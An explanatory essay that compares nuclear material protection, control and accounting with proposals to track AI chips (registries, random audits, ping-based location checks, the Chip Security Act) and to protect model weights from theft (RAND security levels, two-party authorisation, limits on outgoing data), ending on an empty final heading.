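# Nuclear material protection, control and accounting (MPC&amp;A) as a model for securing AI chips and model weights

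## How nuclear material is guarded, controlled and counted

Material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) is how a holder of nuclear material, such as a company, laboratory, navy or ministry, prevents theft and detects when material is missing. Physical protection means fences, guards and alarms. Material control means the rules and devices that limit who handles the material, and material accounting means measured records of how much there is and where. The United States and Russia built up such systems together at Russian sites from the 1990s. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now look to nuclear practice for ways to secure AI chips and model weights. AI chips are specialised processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. They encode its abilities, and a thief can copy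 them as a file.

Nuclear material is guarded, controlled and counted because obtaining it is the hard part of making a bomb. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. A weapon needs either highly enriched uranium (HEU), with at least 20%, or plutonium, which chemical plants extract from spent reactor fuel in a process called reprocessing. Few enrichment or reprocessing plants exist. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, counted 18 civilian enrichment plants and five commercial reprocessing plants in operation worldwide. A thief who steals HEU or separated plutonium needs neither kind of plant.

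A thief needs little nuclear material to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). The glossary also estimates that a maker with everything ready could turn plutonium or HEU metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, and oxide powder in one to three weeks. Relying on recovering the material after a theft is therefore a poor plan, because there may be so little time to find it.

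### Physical protection

A physical protection system has to detect an intruder, delay him and bring an armed response before he gets away. Delay helps only after detection, because the guards don't set out until the alarm is raised. At a site where the doors and vault take ten minutes to cut through and the guards need six minutes to arrive, they can stop a thief if a sensor on the outer fence raises the alarm. If the only sensor is at the vault door, with three minutes of cutting left, the thief is gone before they arrive.

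These measures do little against an insider, a person with authorised access who steals or helps a thief. *Insider Threats* (Hobbs and Moran, 2015) describes how David Learned Dale, a temporary contractor, stole low enriched uranium powder from a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington in the United States on a Friday night in January 1979. Dale had worked there long enough to know which of the plant's checkpoints, fences and locks he could get past. He got through the checkpoint with his Florida driving licence, which had the same blue background as a permanent employee's badge. He then drove through a gap where a gate had been removed for maintenance, entered through a door whose lock had failed, and wheeled two five-gallon cans of the powder out to his car.

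According to Hobbs and Moran, every theft of HEU or plutonium in the open record involved an insider, though that record is limited and omits thieves who were never caught. Adding guards would not necessarily solve the problem. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

### Material control

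Material control is designed for the possibility that some insiders are thieves. An access list restricts a room or vault to people whose work requires it. Under the two-person rule, nobody handles the material alone, so a thief must recruit a colleague or act in front of one. A seal on a container breaks when someone opens the lid, which reveals the opening but does not prevent it. Each seal has a unique number so that a thief cannot simply fit a new one. Radiation detectors at the exits screen people and bags. Lead can hide a small amount of HEU from them, which is a reason to add a metal detector to find the shielding.

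An exit check can work even when every earlier safeguard has failed. In 2009 a technician at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, tried to leave his work area with a piece of gold solder contaminated with plutonium. He had worked there for more than ten years and had no criminal record. He had apparently tried to clean the gold or its packaging, but a contamination monitor still went off.

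Seals and cameras suit material that stays in one place. Kuperman and colleagues point out that operators of reprocessing plants can seal a tank of plutonium solution, but much of such a plant consists of pipes, valves and pumps that no camera or seal can cover. In those areas, operators have to rely on measuring the material.

### Accounting

Accounting divides a site into areas and closes the books on each at regular intervals, much as a shop takes stock. The difference between the books and the shelf is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

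MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be there, and the last comes from a new measurement. If an area opens with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should hold 110 kg. If staff measure 109 kg, the MUF is 1 kg.

The significance of a kilogram of MUF depends on the form of the material. When the material is in sealed, numbered containers, staff can count them, and the IAEA's rule is that MUF should be zero. Any other figure means a mistake or a loss, and someone must find out which. The same applies to AI chips, which are also separate objects. At Wilmington, Dale's ransom letter quoted the serial numbers of the stolen cans, and the plant manager confirmed the loss by checking for them. But the theft took place on a Friday, and the manager learned of it on the Monday, from the thief. Staff can detect a loss from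 a list of items only if they compare it with what is in the store. The comparison also depends on the seals, because a can with the right number may have the wrong contents.

Powders, liquids and gases are harder to account for. Powder sticks in the cracks and corners of equipment, scrap and waste are hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. Some material unaccounted for (MUF) is therefore normal in a plant that processes material in bulk, and the practical question is how large a theft it could conceal.

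A reprocessing plant on the scale of Japan's Rokkasho plant handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% for this kind of plant, or about 80 kg. The annual balance therefore cannot rule out a loss of about 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity.

The 80 kg is only one standard deviation, so a loss must be much larger to be detected reliably. Even with no theft, the MUF would be more than 80 kg away from zero in about one year out of three. To keep false alarms down to 5%, the operator must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A loss of exactly 132 kg would then trigger the alarm only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be 3.29 standard deviations, or about 263 kg, which is enough for 33 bombs. A thief who took a single significant quantity would set off the alarm with a probability of about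 6%, compared with 5% if he had taken nothing. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990, with a slightly smaller throughput, and got 246 kg. Lyman (2005) revisited Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and listed a series of large discrepancies that had since come to light.

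More frequent stocktaking would make smaller losses detectable. The same plant handles about 154 kg in a week, and with a 1% error on that amount, the smallest detectable loss is roughly 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, so doing one every week would leave no time for production. Instruments can estimate the plutonium inside running equipment without a shutdown, but they introduce errors of their own. A thief could also stay under every weekly threshold by taking a little each week. Making the alarm more sensitive would cause more false alarms, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that where these are frequent, operators learn to ignore the system or switch it off.

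Still, accounting sometimes reveals problems that nothing else does. At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken feed pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a closed cell. Several safety instruments were faulty. The first sign of the leak was a gap in the accounts, in March 2005, between the amount of plutonium that had supposedly entered the plant and the amount measured there. Lyman reports that the pipe had been leaking for eight months by then.

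### The theft at Luch

The best-documented theft of bomb-grade uranium took place at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a state nuclear institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer there, weighed out highly enriched uranium (90% uranium-235) for the research teams and kept the records of it. In 1992, prices in Russia rose faster than his salary, and he read a newspaper story about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium.

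Smirnov explained his method in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov* (the title has his first name wrong). He waited until his colleagues were out smoking, filled a small glass vial with about 60 grams of uranium, wiped it clean, and carried it home in his bag to a jar on the balcony. Hobbs and Moran estimate that he did this 25 to 30 times in three and a half months. Investigators put the total at 1,538 grams. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, also give about 1.5 kg, taken between May and September 1992. Luch never noticed that the uranium was missing. On 9 October, police stopped Smirnov at Podolsk station because he was standing with neighbours they suspected of stealing batteries, and he had the uranium with him.

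Luch's accounting system allowed around 3% of the material to be written off as "irretrievable loss", meaning spills and residues. Smirnov worked tidily, lost less than the allowance, and kept about 1% a month for himself. If his figures are right, he handled some 44 kg a month, and the allowance would have covered the disappearance of 1.3 kg every month. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* instead gives the whole 1.5 kg he took as 1% of the facility's material, but Smirnov is probably the more reliable source because he did the weighing. A 1994 analysis quoted by PBS also found that one Luch storeroom kept finished uranium in unmarked containers, and that staff measured the enriched uranium only at the end of the production cycle.

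The material Smirnov stole contained about 1.4 kg of uranium-235, an eighteenth of what the IAEA defines as a significant quantity. At his pace, he would have needed about five years to collect a full significant quantity, though a buyer with several suppliers could have acquired it faster.

Fences could not stop Smirnov because he was allowed inside them. The accounts failed because the loss limit was wide and he wrote the entries himself. Material control could have made up for these weaknesses, but there was almost none: he worked alone, nobody searched bags, and there was no detector at the gate. Camp, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, judges that a two-person rule and stronger physical security would probably have exposed or prevented the theft. Material control also depends on accounting, because two colleagues can agree to steal together and lead can shield uranium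 from a detector. If both happened, only a tight loss limit, with someone other than the thieves weighing the material, would show that uranium was leaving.

### MPC&A and safeguards

Many proposals for AI borrow from international safeguards, a related nuclear practice that uses much of the same equipment as MPC&A for a different purpose. In MPC&A, the holder of the material checks it, usually under a national regulator, to guard against theft by outsiders or its own staff. In safeguards, IAEA inspectors check whether the state itself has diverted material, which means removing it from its declared peaceful use to make weapons or for purposes unknown.

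The reliability of a plant's accounts depends on who might take the material. A plant manager who fears theft wants accurate figures because he is the first to suffer from an error, but a government that is diverting plutonium wants false ones, and it controls the plant. The IAEA's glossary lists ways a government might cheat, such as falsifying records, tampering with cameras, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection. Inspectors therefore treat the operator's accounts as a declaration to be tested, and they bring their own seals, cameras and measurements.

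Each system also leaves out things the other covers. Lyman notes that the IAEA has no formal authority over theft by criminals or terrorists, and that vetting employees lies outside its remit. In nuclear-weapon states it inspects only facilities chosen from a list the government provides, so the material in weapons programmes depends on the holder's own MPC&A. The two systems overlap in accounting. Lyman argues that national accounts good enough to let the IAEA catch a cheating operator would also help an honest operator catch a thief. Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher (2014), in *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting*, go further, proposing that all states keep daily inventories, with sealed containers and unique identifying numbers, and share part of the data with each other or with an international authority.

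The two practices differ most once something is missing. The holder can lock the gates, search the building and call the police. After Dale's letter arrived, General Electric closed the Wilmington plant for two days to look for the cans, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation arrested him within the week. IAEA inspectors cannot search a country or arrest anyone. They ask the state for an explanation, and if they never get a satisfactory one, the agency's governing board can report the state to the United Nations Security Council. Disputes can last a long time without reaching that point. By 1994 a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai-mura in Japan had a MUF of about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities, which the operator attributed to powder stuck in its equipment. The IAEA could not confirm this from outside the sealed work boxes and asked the operator to cut them open. The operator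 refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the boxes, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

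## Counting and locating AI chips

Many proposals for tracking AI chips start from a comparison with uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares the two production chains. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills refine it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into reactor fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. Each step is long, difficult and expensive, which gives outsiders a chance to monitor it.

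In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues concede that the analogy between chips and uranium is inexact. A chip processes data, so it resembles a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, more than the uranium itself, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. Someone who steals enough HEU has the hardest part of a bomb, whereas someone who steals a centrifuge has a small share of the capacity to make HEU and needs many more machines and time to run them. A count of chips can therefore put an upper bound on how fast their holder could train a model, but it does not show which models the holder has trained.

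### Verifying a national count

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) works out how inspectors could check a country's count of its chips. Baker's aim is to show that methods from nuclear treaties would be enough to build such a scheme, not to recommend it. The scheme belongs to safeguards rather than MPC&A because it is meant to detect cheating by the government that declares the chips.

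Every cutting-edge AI chip would carry a unique identifier. Governments would declare each chip's number, type and location to an international organisation, and also declare the machines that make chips. Governments could keep the chips only in factories, data centres, warehouses and scrapping plants, or in transit between them, and a chip found anywhere else would itself be a violation.

Inspectors would check whether a government makes more chips than it declares by putting instruments on a factory's chip-making machines, comparing its purchases of materials with its output, and monitoring what leaves the site. They would look for secret factories using satellite images and the sales records of the few firms that supply chip factories.

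At data centres and warehouses, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the declared list, and the operator would have to produce those chips. An operator could claim that a missing chip had been shipped that morning, so Baker suggests requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum time before shipping it on. Inspectors would also watch old chips being destroyed, or owners would store them until they were obsolete.

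Checking the list cannot reveal chips that were never on it. Inspectors would also count the chips in server rooms, compare the building with its plans to find secret rooms, and guard the exits so that staff could not remove chips before inspectors reached them. Finding a whole undeclared data centre is harder, and the nuclear record suggests that inspectors would need intelligence tips or exceptional powers. Baker found four countries where the IAEA had investigated secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

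### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If D chips out of N are missing and inspectors check n at random, the probability that they find at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − D/N)^n

Suppose 1,000 chips are missing from a data centre that declares 100,000. An inspector who checks a declared chip at random has a 99% chance of finding it in place. The chance of finding all of 300 randomly chosen chips in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of revealing that chips are missing. The size of the site hardly matters if the same share is missing, so 300 checks would work equally well if 10,000 chips were missing from a million. Smaller losses are much harder to find. For the same 95% chance, inspectors need about 3,000 checks if 100 of the 100,000 chips are missing, and 95,000 if only one is.

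Baker uses nearly the same formula to estimate the inspection work needed worldwide. The estimate assumes 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than existed in 2023, and a violation that requires 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. That is at most about four times the number of items in the IAEA's annual stocktaking, which Baker puts at about 140,000.

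The arithmetic assumes that nobody can forge identifiers and that the operator cannot choose the sample or move chips during the check. An operator who can copy identifiers can attach them to dummies. If he learns the sample a day early, he can borrow any missing chips in the sample from another site, and the probability of detection falls from 95% to zero.

### Later proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a chip registry run by the United States and its allies. Sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and the registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. This "chain of custody" is the part of these proposals closest to MPC&A, because it gives each company a reason to guard its stock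 and check its customers. Random audits would test the records, and countries that stayed outside the arrangement could not buy new chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would forbid large training runs. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would hand over a register of these chips within 120 days and update it every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice of any transfer and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. This would close a loophole like the one Smirnov used at Luch, where he hid his thefts within an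 allowance for lost material.

The draft's weak point is that its threshold is far below what anyone can detect from outside. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a secret data centre with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. Below about 10,000, the treaty depends on each government's own police and sales records, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could deliberately undermine the search. Random checks would not solve this either, because inspectors would need to examine about 16,000 chips to find 17 missing from a declared 100,000.

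Even a perfect count of AI chips does not show how they are being used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six ways to check the chips' use as well as their presence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors could use the sensors to estimate how much computation a data centre had done, then compare that with the work its operator declared. This is similar to the material balance at a plutonium plant, and it also has a margin of error. According to the paper, many of the technical tools have yet to be built or tested, but whistleblower programmes could start soon.

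### Smuggling

None of these schemes has been implemented yet. The existing controls are American export restrictions, which have limited sales of the most advanced US AI chips to China since 2022. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

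The number of smuggled AI chips is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those cases add up to a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security have used these cases to model the total, but their results depend on how much smuggling they assume has gone undetected. If the known cases account for half of the total, the true number is twice the minimum, and if they account for a tenth, it is ten times the minimum.

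Most of this smuggling involves buying chips, not stealing them. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a typical smuggler sets up a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, buys the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and closes the company. MPC&A would do little to stop this, because it relies on an honest holder who wants to keep the chips. It would help a data centre whose own technicians were stealing chips, but when the buyer intends to divert them, the seller or its government needs an independent check, as in nuclear safeguards.

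The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has some inspectors abroad and receives tips. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts a Reuters finding that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments. But a tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the chips.

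### Checking location by timing a signal

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five ways for BIS to verify where exported chips are: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only visits and a form of geolocation that times a "ping" met all four criteria. The others fell short on security. GPS, for example, is easy to fake, and its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

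In a ping check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a built-in secret key. The server measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within about 400 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. Diverting a chip from Europe to China would add tens of milliseconds of delay, not the few microseconds Belfield gives.

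The method has several limits:

- A slow reply may come from a distant chip or from a congested network, so it proves little.
- Near a border the method is too coarse. A reply to Hanoi after 4 milliseconds could come from Hanoi or from Nanning in China, about 330 km away.
- A chip that is switched off cannot reply. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that pings give little information during shipping and storage, which is when many diversions happen.
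- The ping locates the key. If a smuggler could extract the key from the chip, he could leave it on a computer in Malaysia and take the chip to China.

Better hardware could make the key harder to extract. In a 2024 report for CNAS, Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand a state acting covertly would take two to five years to develop, and that weaker versions could be ready in months. Scher and colleagues, who rely on these figures, saw no significant progress in the following year.

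Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen also simulated more than 10 million scenarios of cost and smuggling, and visits by inspectors never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They still want inspectors to follow up suspicious results, since a missing reply is only a reason to go and check. The estimated cost of pings is modest. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, gives an estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software version and run it for several years. Another IAPS estimate was 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. By comparison, 450,000 smuggled chips would be worth about $14 billion at the 2025 price of an H100.

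### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. As of 5 December 2026, it is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted an exported chip to a forbidden destination. The 2025 bill allowed 180 days. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be pings, on-site audits or statements by the companies. Company statements are the weakest of these because a smuggler would sign a false one. Rehman also points out that the audits need only be "periodic". If owners know the date, they can move chips beforehand, which defeats the random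 sample.

Supporters want to put the measure into the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-November the measure was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). That day senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how his company's chips may have reached China and in what numbers (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). Huang had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

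The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's engineers may disagree. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But developers have already demonstrated ping checks on H100s, so the claim that the method is infeasible looks weak.

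The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Nvidia fears that foreign customers will suspect a hidden "kill switch" in any chip that reports its location, and will buy from Huawei instead. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes from the 2025 text says only that the bill must not be read as requiring one. That might not reassure a suspicious customer. However, Huawei's chips were still far behind in 2025, so many customers had no good alternative.

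### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in two respects. Staff can count them exactly, and very few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the nuclear-related goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in chip production depend on a single company. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

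Having few chip manufacturers makes chips easier to track only if those manufacturers know who their customers are. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A registry would have counted those chips correctly but listed the front companies as their owners. China is also building its own chip industry, which an American-led registry would not cover.

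Finding a chip outside the accounting system is harder than finding plutonium. Chips emit no radiation, so a detector at a port or factory gate cannot distinguish them from other electronics. Unlike HEU, they are also ordinary commercial goods, and vendors in Shenzhen have openly sold H100s.

Chips lose their value within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands. This helps the controls, because a country cannot stockpile chips for long and has to keep buying new ones. Missing chips also gradually stop mattering as they age, but a registry has to add a new generation of chips every year or two.

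Chips also have no fixed equivalent of a significant quantity. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because that many would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the point at which their treaty bans a training run. If better algorithms let a developer reach the same abilities with a quarter of the operations, 16 chips would need only six months. Scher and colleagues expect that the 16-chip limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight. Inspectors would then have to detect smaller losses, which random checks are more likely to miss.

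The most serious difference from nuclear material is that people can use chips remotely from another country. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, train a model on them and download the result. The chips would pass every count and respond to every ping on time. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that Congress should monitor who buys chips and what they do with them, rather than try to confine hardware that is designed to be modular and mobile. Its suggestions include closer monitoring of cloud computing, which would cover rented chips. New rules from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) apply to remote computing access as well as to shipments of advanced chips, and target Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but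 Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). To enforce limits on remote access, officials need to know who the data centres' customers are, which no chip inventory records. Someone who obtains the weights of a finished model can skip the training, and needs far fewer chips to run the model than to train it.

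## Protecting model weights from theft

A company that trains an AI model usually wants to keep the weights to itself, so protecting weights resembles MPC&A more than tracking exported chips does. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND worked out what this protection would take. It interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to reach a weight file, from tricking an employee out of a password to an armed break-in.

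### Attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL), the protection that would probably stop it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
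| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading states' agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders have far less money than a criminal gang, but they already have access. A developer needs two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

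The experts agreed about the lower levels but much less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The lists of measures for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, which depends partly on hardware that did not exist then.

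### The main measures

Many of the measures reduce the number of places where a thief could find the weights. At SL3, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed locations. Setting up a new full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Forgotten copies are a particular danger because training runs leave behind intermediate versions that the security team may not know about.

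RAND also suggests limiting access, with no more than 20 people able to copy the weights. Another 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 could run their own programs on them with a cap on the output. Everyone else would use the model through an interface that doesn't let them read the file. This interface needs careful design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time would let an engineer copy them all by calling it repeatedly.

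An insider-threat programme covers the people who still have access to the weights. It screens them every six months and teaches all employees to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Foreign agents can make it easier to recruit an insider by hiding who they are. For example, an agent might pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive.

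Finally, outsiders test the defences. At SL3, a specialist team tries to reach the weights using the system's code and an employee's login details. At SL4, software inside the protected area constantly tries to send data to the internet. Many classified government networks run the same kind of test, and one expert told RAND that these networks make about 300 unintended connections a year.

### How much comes from nuclear practice

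Most of these measures come from cybersecurity and the handling of classified information, and resemble nuclear security measures only in general type. The clear exception is at SL4, where RAND recommends vetting people with direct access to the weights under a program equivalent to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons.

Physical protection corresponds to a hardened data centre. At SL3, anyone entering from the street has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints to reach the servers, and guards search the premises about once an hour. At SL5, the guards are armed. Unlike plutonium, though, model weights can be stolen remotely by a hacker who bypasses all these defences through the network.

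For model weights, the equivalent of the two-person rule is two-party authorisation, in which a second employee has to approve any sensitive action. The digital version has an extra weakness, because a hacker who controls two employees' laptops can propose a change on one and approve it on the other. SL4 therefore also requires a wait of at least 24 hours before anyone can change the code that controls access to the weights, which gives the real employees time to object.

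Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put several such measures in place in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to weights, a rule that staff computers run only approved programs, and preliminary limits on outgoing data. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, which puts them nearer to SL3 than SL4. Their number is weak evidence of security, because a thief often needs only one open route.

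These commitments are voluntary. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger security as models become more capable, but according to its ASL-3 report, the company may turn measures off if it decides a model does not need them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but does not set a minimum level of security.

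### Limits on outgoing data

Limits on outgoing data do the job of exit detectors. They exploit the size of the weight file, which for some leading models was already a terabyte or more in 2024. The time needed to copy 1 terabyte (10^12 bytes) depends on the speed of the connection:

- At 10 megabytes a second, it takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.
- At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

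Like a thick vault door, a limit on data transfer speed delays theft but does not detect it, so it helps only if someone notices the theft in time.

The theft could take much less than 116 days, because that figure assumes that the thief needs the whole file, cannot shrink it and has only one way out, any of which could be wrong. RAND warns that models still work fairly well when each weight takes up only 4 bits. If the original uses 16 bits, the thief needs only 250 gigabytes, which takes 29 days. Some models consist of many specialised parts, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous, which would cut the time to about a week. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the file is a tenth of its actual size, or less. Developers also have to keep phones and drives out of the server room, because a 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

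The limit suggested for SL4 is much stricter than 100 kilobytes a second. All the connections out of a protected site together could carry only about 5% of the size of the weights in a year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes (roughly 260 English words) a second. A popular chatbot sends out far more text than that, so its developer would have to spread the service over many sites, each with its own limit. A thief who got into several of them could combine the parts of the weights taken from each. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive.

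Individual quotas work better against one dishonest employee than against a hacker. RAND gives the example of 50 accounts, each limited to 1 gigabyte of output a month. An employee using only his own account would need about 21 years to take the 250-gigabyte version, while a hacker who controlled all 50 would need five months.

### Why an inventory cannot reveal a copy

Material accounting cannot detect the theft of model weights because copying a file leaves the original in place and the inventory unchanged. Luch could have discovered Smirnov's thefts by measuring its uranium more accurately, but measuring a weight file cannot show whether someone has copied it.

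The holder cannot recover stolen weights either. Smirnov still had the uranium when the police caught him, but police who seize a stolen drive cannot know how many copies the thief has made. One theft can also supply any number of users. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

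Access logs can still serve some of the purposes of accounting. A log records who opened the file, when, and how much data they took away, so it can reveal a theft in progress. At SL4, the hardware prevents anyone from editing the logs, which would rule out the arrangement at Luch, where the thief was responsible for the accounting records.

A developer can also account for the data leaving a site instead of the stock inside it. At SL4, staff have to match all traffic to a small set of known uses, and anything else raises an alarm. This accounting has a margin of error too. If a site sends out 10 terabytes a month and staff cannot explain 1% of it, a thief could take 100 gigabytes a month within the unexplained part and have the 250-gigabyte version in two and a half months. Logs also depend on the security of the system that keeps them. According to RAND, most state-level hacking groups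 operate for years before anyone discovers them.

A register of authorised copies is most useful when a developer supplies its model to customers who run it on their own machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a system for this from the company OPAQUE. The customer receives encrypted weights. To decrypt them, the customer's server must use signatures from its processors to prove to a "key broker" that it is an approved machine running an approved program. The broker then releases a key that only this program on this machine can use. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change.

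This resembles a numbered seal on a container and, like the seal, depends on being hard to forge. Pogorelec points out that the broker cannot distinguish a genuine machine from an attacker who has extracted the signing key from one. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100, but the public demonstration uses simulated evidence instead of evidence from real chips. The register also covers only authorised copies. Someone who obtains the decrypted weights does not need a key from the broker, so their copy will not be listed.

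### Weapon designs as a closer comparison

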